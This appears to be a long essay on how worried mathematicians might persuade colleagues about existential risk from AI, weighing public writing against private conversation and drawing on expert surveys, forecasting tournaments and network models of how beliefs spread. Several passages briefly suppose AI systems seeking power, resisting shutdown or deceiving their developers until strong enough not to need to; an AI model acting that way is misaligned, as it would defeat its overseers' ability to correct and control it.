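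In August 2026 Xiaoyu He addressed the profession more directly in "Existential Risk from AI: An Exposition for Mathematicians". As Gamburd describes it, the essay takes the form of a mathematical paper, with numbered statements and a section of objections. It starts from a fear mathematicians already have, that AI may soon end mathematics as they know it. Xiaoyu He calls this proposition "just a corollary of a much broader conjecture", meaning that it follows easily from a larger claim. If AI comes to outdo people at everything, it will outdo them at mathematics too.

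This cleverly connects the two fears, but the audience will notice that a true corollary doesn't prove the conjecture, so the essay has to argue for the larger claim separately.

Xiaoyu He also argues that mathematicians have unusual leverage over the larger problem because gains in AI's mathematical ability speed up AI research, universities supply many of the labs' staff, and many unsolved safety problems are mathematical. Xiaoyu He suggests that mathematicians tend to cope with heavy subjects by absorbing themselves in "enticing little puzzles", and calls this a form of dissociation. That criticism could also apply to Levine's invitation to the profession, which consists largely of enticing puzzles. Levine leaves the general case for existential risk to a footnote recommending Xiaoyu He's essay. Another footnote contains the invitation's starkest advice, that the safest path may be not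 to build such minds at all until there is a sound science of AI.

A follow-up FAQ by Xiaoyu He supplies much of what the taxonomy omits. It suggests that mathematicians start a reading group, contact the AI safety group at their university, try a short fellowship or apply for research money. The mathematician who wrote in July had no good answer when colleagues asked what to do, but could have sent them this FAQ a month or two later. Xiaoyu He may or may not be the same person. The July author was hesitating over whether to write for mathematicians, and Xiaoyu He then did so, but many other worried mathematicians could have done the same.

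LessWrong, where the July post had appeared, automatically rejected a post linking to the FAQ before any human reader had judged the FAQ's advice. Two AI models had helped write the FAQ, and the forum does not accept AI-assisted text. It applies this rule unevenly, since Levine had been able to announce, in the comments on *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a collection of open problems that grew out of more than a hundred pages by Claude and GPT.

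Disclosure of AI help may matter even more to mathematicians than to the forum. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay by M. Weinreich, argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics and predicts that people will soon not want their names associated with it. Someone who agrees with Weinreich is unlikely to read an essay on extinction that a chatbot helped draft, even though Weinreich and Xiaoyu He might both be pleased if fewer mathematicians worked for AI companies.

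### How the profession has responded

Mathematicians tend to acknowledge this writing and then turn back to mathematics. Gamburd quotes Xiaoyu He's essay at some length in an endnote, then remarks that "the present essay confines itself to the corollary". The first section of Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is headed "AI will kill us all" and opens with the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman also asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will surpass people at every mental task. But the essay's proposal is an academic consortium that would give researchers powerful AI tools while protecting their unpublished ideas. This could be very useful to mathematicians, but it would do nothing about a system that people can't control.

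Weinreich mentions Tsimerman's fear that AI might destroy the world, but objects to his repeated claims that AI will become far better than people at mathematics and that professional research will have to change. In Weinreich's view, these claims leave mathematicians feeling that they have no choice but to use AI and so make themselves obsolete. This is a fair complaint about how the message makes mathematicians feel, even if that feeling doesn't follow logically from the claims. Public speakers can't control which part of their message people focus on, and this audience is bound to notice the part about mathematics.

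Public campaigns for mathematics itself have drawn more mathematicians. More than a hundred of them launched the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September 2026, and it soon had about 700 members. The Leiden Declaration collected thousands of signatures. Joining or signing takes little effort, and most who did probably agreed beforehand, so these numbers don't measure persuasion. They do show that public writing can reach and organise mathematicians when it is about their own work. There is no comparable list of mathematicians concerned about existential risk, perhaps because few believe in it or because nobody has compiled one.

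### What each method can and cannot do

Wilson makes the boldest case for addressing the public. Wilson argues that great changes in society, especially in response to threats to survival, came when public feeling changed and forced institutions to respond, not from experts having "quiet conversations behind closed doors". On this view, AI safety needs a mass movement of the same kind. The claim is hard to test, because public alarm and quiet lobbying usually happen at the same time. It also matters less if the aim is to keep a few hundred mathematicians out of frontier labs, since they can decline jobs there without any change in the law.

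But those few hundred people are scattered, and most of them probably have no close colleague who worries about extinction. A mathematician in a department where nobody mentions the subject can still come across Xiaoyu He's essay or a recording of the Harvard event. Without public writing and events, such people would usually not encounter the arguments.

Public arguments also have the advantage that strangers can check them. Listeners in the experiments with AI persuaders seldom noticed false claims, and in a private conversation nobody else is there to notice them. Any sceptic in the profession can look for the weak step in a published essay and point it out, and a mathematician who has read both the essay and the reply can judge the argument better than one who has only heard it from a friend. The argument should survive this scrutiny if existential risk is as serious as Xiaoyu He thinks,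 and otherwise fewer people will change careers needlessly.

Public writing and events are much easier to ignore than private conversation. Gamburd could set aside the whole question in one sentence, which would be hard to do to a friend across a table. Going public is also riskier for the person who does it, because a clumsy essay can put off a whole department instead of one colleague, and it stays online under its author's name. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal and a job at OpenAI, so he can bear being known as the mathematician who expects catastrophe. The same reputation could hurt a postdoc's chances with a hiring committee. The July author's reluctance to write for mathematicians therefore seems reasonable, even though the results so far don't show that writing fails.

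### Most persuaders use both

People usually combine conversation with published writing. The mathematician who persuaded twenty colleagues talked to them and then pointed them to IABIED or a review of it, so the writing may account for some of those successes. Wilson became interested in short texts partly because friends and relatives seemed moved by the ones they agreed to read, though it took a conversation to get them to agree.

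Private conversations also supply material for public writing and events. Nielsen (2023) wrote *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* as an imaginary interview, after struggling with more conventional forms, and describes it as an "idealized distillation of conversations I've had with many people". The thinking took several months, though Nielsen had expected it to take weeks. Kestin, similarly, went on stage at Harvard with objections that other people had supplied beforehand. A writer who has heard objections from twenty colleagues can answer them all in print, which makes a general essay a little more like the tailored message that did so well in the experiment on conspiracy beliefs.

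This makes it hard to tell which method was responsible. To separate their effects, a mathematician could randomly divide acquaintances into three groups, sending the first Xiaoyu He's essay with a one-line note, talking to the second without recommending anything, and doing both with the third. Until someone tries this, combining the two seems the best option for an individual mathematician. A friend can get a colleague to start reading, and the colleague can then work through the rest of the argument alone, with time to look for a mistake and without anyone waiting for an answer.

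## Whether sceptical experts lack the arguments or reject them

A mathematician who works through the case for existential risk on their own may still decide it is wrong. A colleague could change many minds by explaining the argument properly if most sceptics have never heard it or know only a caricature of it. But if they know it well and disagree, another conversation will mostly repeat what they have already rejected.

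### How much AI experts know about AI safety

The best evidence that sceptics lack information comes from a survey of AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people who worked or had published in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, including these:

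| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Most goals give a system reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
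| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A more specialised kind of statistical model | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is one of the main steps in the usual argument for existential risk, but only 21 per cent of the experts knew the term well or fairly well. More may have known the idea, since about half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Also, 41 per cent were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a term from their own subject, so not knowing a term is weak evidence of not knowing the argument behind it.

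Experts who knew the safety concepts tended to worry more. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

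Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing AI safety vocabulary and worrying about the risks can't establish this, because worry may come first. Someone who is already alarmed will read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while someone who finds the subject silly has no reason to. A person's job could also explain both. The safety researchers knew the vocabulary best, and they disagreed strongly that people overstate the risks, scoring 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics. There were only about ten safety researchers, but that is enough to account for much of a correlation this weak.

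Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is a better test because each expert was randomly assigned one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the technologist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and the warnings had no clear advantage over the magazine article. If sceptics only lacked information, the warnings should have done better. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Five minutes of reading may also be too little to fill a gap in someone's knowledge.

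### Avoiding the subject

A mathematician can also stay ignorant of the arguments on purpose. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) admits that he did. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation about the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was never released. He mainly argued that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants. He now calls his objections from that time "layer-1 arguments", meaning objections that come to mind first and have well-known replies. He compares them to climate deniers' claims that anyone could answer with a quick search.

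The information had been within Gowers's reach, but he writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about the risk because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years and did little about it. For a similar reason, he had never read *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer's book on the treatment of animals, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

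Nielsen thinks this kind of avoidance is common, having met many sceptics who never seriously tried to understand the best version of the argument and looked only for small flaws that would let them dismiss it. Some people find thinking about death on such a scale too unpleasant. Others have learned to ignore wild-sounding predictions, which is usually sensible.

Gowers began to study the subject after agreeing to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. Later Jessica Wang, a mathematician who had moved towards AI safety, sat next to him at a conference dinner and gave him a copy of IABIED. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected. He had already accepted that he would have to read it before Wang gave it to him, so her gift was not the only cause. Still, a colleague can help someone who is avoiding the subject in a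 way that an essay can't, because the essay is one of the things that person is avoiding.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, and he has not come to hold a high p(doom). He hopes only that readers who dismiss the risk will learn the standard replies to their objections. A persuader might reasonably count that as a success, but it would not show up in a tally of people whose p(doom) is above 5 per cent.

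### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, a long and serious discussion should bring their views much closer to those of people who worry. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and two were experts.

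Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population tiny or desperately poor for a million years.

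| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates. The concerned group changed theirs more, but not always because of the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 was released.

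This is strong evidence that some sceptics know the argument and reject it. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and asked them to find the sources of their disagreement, not to convert each other. A mathematician who has never thought about extinction is more like the AI researchers in Gates's interviews who had not heard of alignment than a superforecaster with 80 hours of study.

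The participants disagreed mainly about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Modest differences on each of these four points can produce an enormous difference in p(doom). Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly, and a person gives each a 70 per cent chance of doing so, assuming the previous ones have. Multiplying the four chances gives a p(doom) of 24 per cent. Someone who gives each one 18 per cent gets 0.1 per cent. These results are close to the two groups' starting estimates. The calculation is only an illustration, however, and leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons.

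On the same assumptions, someone who gives each step slightly less than an even chance has a p(doom) of about 5 per cent. A persuader could therefore ask a sceptical colleague which step seems least likely and discuss that one. If the colleague gives three of the steps 70 per cent and the fourth 5 per cent, their p(doom) is under 2 per cent. Raising the fourth to 70 per cent as well would bring it to 24 per cent.

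The four disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future. It is hard to guess which side mathematicians would take on such arguments, because they are used to long chains of reasoning but also know that one weak step can ruin a proof.

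The groups were much closer on the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. So a low p(doom) for this century doesn't necessarily mean a person thinks AI is safe.

### Whether the sceptics forecast AI well

The adversarial collaboration followed a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38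 per cent among superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's other questions that now have answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

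The scores don't show that the superforecasters are also wrong about extinction, though a mathematician who watched AI go from olympiad problems to research in about a year may be especially inclined to think so. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. People who forecast the short term well were no more or less worried about extinction than people who forecast it badly. The results weaken one reason for scepticism, the expectation that AI will improve slowly, but they provide little evidence about whether it will have dangerous goals.

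### What "above 5 per cent" means

The July author counted colleagues who reached a p(doom) above 5 per cent, which is almost exactly the figure that divides AI researchers in half. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Different people received different versions of the extinction question. The broadest version, which Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience, drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean.

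A mathematician whose estimate is above 5 per cent is therefore more worried than at least half of those AI researchers. But the question set no date and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so its answers aren't directly comparable with the forecasts for 2100. Counting outcomes other than extinction can make a large difference. One reader of the adversarial collaboration's results thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

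The people who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI risk. In the journal version of the study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but respondents may still have differed in opinion from otherwise similar researchers who didn't respond.

The 2023 median seems to be the newest one published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round of the survey but lists its results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark when it put the same question to 241 AI models. The models' 10 per cent does not independently confirm the researchers' estimates, because the models learned from what people have written. Researchers' opinions may well have changed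 since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But a person can favour a slowdown for many reasons, whether their p(doom) is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

There seems to be no such survey of mathematicians. The closest is *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and October 2026. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. None of the listed questions was about extinction, but one respondent volunteered that they would consider moving into AI safety if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could help. In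 *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) invited mathematicians to explain their views on AI in their own words, but warned that the exercise would not be a rigorous survey.

Green (2026) announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians in Britain's national academy of sciences had written to its president to say that the speed of AI development should worry people. He invited other mathematicians to add their names. The letter makes it harder to dismiss the concern as a fringe view within mathematics, but it can't show what the typical mathematician thinks, because those who disagreed had no reason to sign.

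### Objections that more reading may not remove

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman knows the case for AI extinction risk and rejects it. He traces it to the writing of I. J. Good in 1965 and Vernor Vinge in 1983, and one of his main objections is that its central term, "self-improvement", is imprecise. The term can mean that a program gets better at the board game Go by playing against itself within a framework that people designed, or that a program rewrites parts of its own code and tests the changes. In his view, neither comes close to a system whose general intelligence keeps accelerating without human help. An argument that starts with the weaker meanings and ends with the strongest changes its definition partway through, which a mathematician would not accept in a proof.

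A sceptic can extend this complaint to the probability itself. Nobody has defined "goal" or "far more capable than people" precisely enough to measure, so the 70 per cent and 18 per cent in the calculation above are only impressions, and multiplying them does not make them more exact. Klainerman quotes the technology executive Shyam Sankar, who similarly objects to putting "uncertain prophecies into an equation". Gowers comes close to doing that when he reasons that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives on average.

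Proponents have two reasonable answers. The first is that the case need not depend on self-improvement. Nielsen assumes only that people eventually build systems, by whatever route, that outperform them at almost everything, and asks what such systems would make possible. The second is that vague premises don't support a tiny probability any better than a large one. Nielsen concedes that the arguments rest partly on toy models, which are deliberately simplified, but points out that early climate science did too. Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they trusted different simple models, and satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison helps both sides, because the warning turned out to be right but nobody could have been sure at the time.

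Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, raise another objection to IABIED, that no observation could prove its argument wrong. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. In their view, the book argues from parables and a comparison with evolution, and makes no testable predictions about present-day AI. They say Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence of alien motives, but when it behaves well, say it was only trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made biscuits plans to poison the office.

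They also dispute the comparison with evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only indirectly, through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore expect AI systems to match their developers' intentions much more closely than people match what evolution selected for. And they expect companies to find and fix problems, as engineers did with cars and planes, while AI is still too weak to take over.

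Readers who replied to the essay thought it demanded the wrong kind of evidence. Some dangerous behaviour might not appear in weaker models, such as a system deceiving its developers until it is powerful enough not to need to. If so, good behaviour today is only weak evidence of safety. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish motives would also be dangerous, so the argument doesn't depend on AI having alien motives. These replies are fair, but they confirm part of the complaint, because if the worst behaviour appears only once it is too late to correct, no earlier experiment can settle the question.

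Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether tests would find AI systems able to operate on their own and resist shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The sceptics' low estimates therefore seem about as hard to refute as the high ones. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by then, which suggests that even careful forecasters rely heavily on people they trust.

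To find out whether a sceptical colleague lacks the arguments or rejects them, a persuader can ask how a well-informed opponent would answer the colleague's main objection. A colleague who doesn't know may not have heard the reply, as Gowers hadn't in January 2025. If the colleague can give the reply and explain why it fails, repeating it is unlikely to persuade them, and the persuader should consider that the colleague may be right.

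Such a colleague may still agree about what to do. Several of the sceptical forecasters thought that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high. Klainerman calls fears of extinction widely exaggerated, yet he objects to companies racing to build machines that surpass people at everything, and wants them to build tools for science and medicine instead. Someone who mainly wants mathematicians to stay out of that race might persuade him more easily by discussing the race than by arguing over his p(doom).

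## How far private persuasion could spread

In *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, the July author described a world in which nobody would need to write for the profession or press the argument on near-strangers. In that world, "1 in 20 mathematicians are already awake" to the risk, and the author only has to create common knowledge that private conversations work. The figure fits the author's own record of about twenty people, though it sounds offhand. If one mathematician in 20 already took the risk seriously and each convinced 19 others, a single round of conversations would cover the whole profession.

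This assumes that everyone agrees and that no two persuaders talk to the same person. If each persuader instead chose 20 mathematicians at random, some people would hear the argument three or four times and about 37 per cent would never hear it. The harder problem is getting 1 in 20 mathematicians to become persuaders.

### How many persuaders it would take

Nobody has an exact count of research mathematicians, partly because many people do research only briefly. Hulek and Teschke (2023), in *How do mathematicians publish?*, found that 44 per cent of authors in zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical publications, have only one paper there. Often that paper came from a doctoral thesis, and its author then left research.

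The 1994 edition of the International Mathematical Union's address book, the *World Directory of Mathematicians*, listed 42,028 people in 69 countries. Research Information's *A service for mathematicians, by mathematicians* reports that over 27,000 researchers write reviews for the MathSciNet database. In *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, Agustín-Aquino (2026) estimates that MathSciNet has about 521,000 author profiles. Agustín-Aquino sampled 401 of them, found that 64.1 per cent had first published before 2005, and divided the 2005 total of 334,000 by that share. This estimate is much too high as a count of working mathematicians because it includes people who have left research or died. One sampled profile belonged to the number theorist Helmut Hasse, who died in 1979.

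| Who counts as a mathematician | Number | 5 per cent of them | Persuaders needed, at 20 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers for MathSciNet | 27,000 | 1,350 | 68 |
| People in the 1994 directory | 42,028 | 2,101 | 105 |
| A round working figure | 50,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| All author profiles, past and present | 521,000 | 26,050 | 1,303 |

If each persuader convinced 20 people, the working figure, 125 persuaders would be enough as long as their social circles never overlapped. That is about three times the number of mathematicians who signed the Royal Society letter on existential risk, though signing a letter is much easier than convincing 20 people.

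Most mathematicians probably could not persuade 20 people. The median author in Agustín-Aquino's sample has three coauthors, and only about the top tenth have 20 or more. People also trust colleagues they have never written with, so coauthor counts understate how many colleagues they trust. Still, the July author may be unusually well connected. If a typical persuader convinced three people, reaching 2,500 would take about 833 persuaders.

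### What overlap does

Mathematicians mostly know others in the same department and field, so persuaders' circles overlap much more than they would if scattered at random. With random circles, 125 groups of 20 drawn from 50,000 mathematicians would reach about 2,440 different people, close to the maximum of 2,500.

Network researchers measure this as clustering, which *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) describes as the extent to which "the friend of my friend is also my friend". In *Ego-centered networks and the ripple effect*, Newman (2001) measured it in a network of about 253,000 mathematicians, linking any two who had written a paper together. Two people who had each written with the same mathematician had a 15 per cent chance of having written with each other. Without any overlap, the average mathematician would have had 47.9 collaborators of collaborators. The actual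 number was 36.4, which is 24 per cent fewer.

If persuaders lost the same share of their reach, each would add about 15 new people instead of 20, and it would take about 165 persuaders instead of 125. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure for coauthorship to friendship. The true loss could be larger, particularly if most persuaders read the same forum and work in the same few fields. If half of each persuader's circle had already heard the argument from someone else, it would take 250 persuaders.

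The people a mathematician knows tend to have more contacts than average, because someone with 100 collaborators is in 100 other people's circles and someone with one collaborator is in only one. Newman calculated that if collaborators were average members of the profession, a mathematician would have had only 15.4 collaborators of collaborators, less than half the actual number. A persuader who asks each colleague whom to talk to next will therefore tend to hear about well-connected people.

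Introductions through coauthors would not reach some mathematicians. About a fifth of the profiles in Agustín-Aquino's sample had no chain of coauthors linking them to the main network, because the mathematician had either always published alone or belonged to a small separate group.

### Whether convinced people convince others

The easiest place to find 125 persuaders is among the people whom earlier persuaders have convinced. A branching model, like those epidemiologists use for outbreaks, shows how far this could go. Let *r* be the average number of others whom each convinced person goes on to convince. One person convinces *r* people, who convince *r*² people between them, who convince *r*³, and so on. When *r* is below 1, the rounds shrink, and one starting person yields

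1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

people in all. When *r* is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until persuaders run short of new people.

If 15 per cent of convinced people become persuaders and each convinces three others, *r* is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. Twenty convinced people would then convince nine more, those nine would convince about four, and the process would stop at about 36 people, including the original 20. These inputs are illustrative. The figure of three is a guess, and the 15 per cent is the share of Gates's respondents who reported a new action at work, though there is no record that any of those actions was persuading a colleague.

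| Share who become persuaders | People each one convinces | *r* | What 20 people become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0.15 | 24 |
| 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 36 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 200 |
| 15% | 20 | 3 | More than 2,500 after five further rounds |

If each new persuader convinced 20 people, as the July author did, *r* would exceed 1 once more than one in 20 convinced people took up persuading. There is no sign that this has happened. The author doesn't mention any of the 20 convincing anyone else, and an *r* of 3 would mean about sixty further converts, many of them probably people the author knows. Private conversations leave few traces, so this omission is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with an *r* well below 1.

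Small differences in *r* matter a lot near 1. An *r* of 0.9 turns 20 people into 200, and 0.95 turns them into 400. Above 1, the spread slows down as persuaders meet more people who already agree. In a standard version of the model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, an *r* of 1.03 would eventually reach about 6 per cent of the profession, and 1.2 would reach about 31 per cent. But with only 20 people to start from, bad luck could easily end the process early. Nobody can estimate *r* for mathematicians closely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1. It must have been close to zero in 2025, when the author's colleagues responded only by staring, and it will change with the news.

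The author could most easily improve the estimate by asking the twenty whether they have brought up the subject with anyone, and what happened. Asking might also raise *r*, since some of them may never have thought of bringing it up.

### Why private belief can stay private

Even if 2,500 mathematicians were privately convinced, the profession could look much as it does now. The political scientist Michael Chwe explains why in *Rational Ritual* (2001), a book about common knowledge. Some choices make sense only if enough other people make them too, so each person needs to know that the others have heard the message as well. One of Chwe's examples is Apple's advertisement for the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer would be more useful to each buyer if many people bought one, and everyone watching the game knew that millions of others were watching.

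Refusing to work for a frontier lab is partly this kind of choice. One mathematician who turns down a job gives up a salary and changes little, since the lab can hire someone else. If a thousand refuse and everyone knows it, the lab has trouble replacing them and the next person finds it easier to refuse.

Private conversations are a poor way to create common knowledge. Each of the twenty colleagues knows what the July author thinks, and the author knows what they think, but they may not know one another's views. Two of them could share an office and each believe that nobody else in the department worries about extinction. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people wrongly think they are alone in a view.

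In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people misrepresenting what they want or believe because of how others would react. When many people do this, each takes the others' silence for disagreement and so stays silent too. Kuran thinks this helps explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part.

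Suppose all ten members of a department privately take AI risk seriously. One will speak up regardless, a second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second person instead waits for two colleagues, the first person speaks and nobody follows, although private opinion hasn't changed. A persuader therefore can't tell from public silence whether the conversations have failed or whether one more person speaking up would lead the rest to follow. A persuader whose conversations have failed could also use this uncertainty to avoid admitting it.

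### Silence among AI researchers

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *the inordinately slow spread of good agi conversations in ml*, applied similar reasoning to people who build AI. He thought many machine-learning researchers had never heard detailed arguments about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), because researchers who changed their minds usually didn't tell their colleagues. They feared sounding strange, and colleagues might take the argument as an attack on the field. Holding back research because of its distant consequences was also foreign to how most scientists work.

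Others in the discussion blamed money, since it is hard to convince people that their own job does harm. Bensinger thought money was a minor factor, because researchers could talk about the subject far more than they did without coming close to resigning. Bensinger proposed that people be much blunter in public about what they already thought in private.

One commenter had tried to raise large-scale risks with colleagues at a big technology company's AI lab. This was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people from their work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as one of "those LessWrong people". The commenter concluded that most engineers take their moral views from social feedback, so better arguments would do little. If that is right, an essay would have little effect on them. The July author could have more influence on friends and students, who value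 the author's approval, but one person can reach only a limited number of people this way.

Another commenter offered a simpler explanation for the slow spread: the arguments are not very strong. On this view, they seem widely accepted in some circles only because the people who like discussing them are the ones who find them convincing. An observer can't tell from people's silence whether they are hiding a belief or don't hold it.

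An anonymous survey can distinguish between the two. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave Bensinger's account some support, because its median estimate of 5 per cent showed more worry than most AI researchers expressed in public. A useful survey of mathematicians would ask each person for their own p(doom) and their guess at their colleagues' median. If the guesses were much lower than the real median, mathematicians would be underestimating how worried their profession is.

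Publishing the result could change behaviour by itself. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this on a different subject in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). Most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half the true figure. Among those men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. This is close to what the July author wanted, since the men only had to change their beliefs about one another, not their own opinions. It worked because most of them already supported women working. A survey of mathematicians might find that hardly any worry about extinction, and publishing that would make the persuader's task harder.

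Signed statements can also help mathematicians speak up. Critch and Tsimerman hoped their taxonomy would spare others the awkwardness of speaking first, and a nervous mathematician can point to the 42 names on the Royal Society letter. Within a department, the July author could ask the twenty for permission to introduce them to one another.

### When one conversation is not enough

The branching model assumes that people need only one contact to be convinced. Damon Centola and Michael Macy question this for many kinds of behaviour in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). They use "simple contagion" for something that can spread through a single contact, such as a disease or news of a job vacancy, and "complex contagion" for something that needs several. People may wait for several sources before they believe a surprising claim, do something that could embarrass them,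 or join an effort that works only if others join.

One mathematician can probably bring the argument for existential risk to a new department, but turning down a job or talking openly about extinction is more likely to need support from several colleagues. Someone who becomes worried after talking to a friend at a conference may drop the subject after returning to a department where nobody else is worried.

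In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola placed 1,528 people in online networks and watched them join a health forum. Everyone in a given comparison had the same number of neighbours and got a message when a neighbour joined. Some networks were clustered, meaning that people's neighbours were largely neighbours of each other, while others had random links. About 54 per cent joined in the clustered networks, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. Hearing from more than one person helped even though signing up for a forum is a trivial commitment.

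Overlap between persuaders is useful if people act only after two different persuaders have convinced them, though it wastes effort if one conversation is enough. Suppose 250 persuaders each talk to 20 mathematicians in a profession of 50,000. If they work in pairs, with both members of each pair talking to the same 20 people, 2,500 mathematicians hear from two persuaders. If they choose people at random, only about 230 do. A persuader who wants colleagues to act should probably concentrate on one department or research group before moving on to the next.

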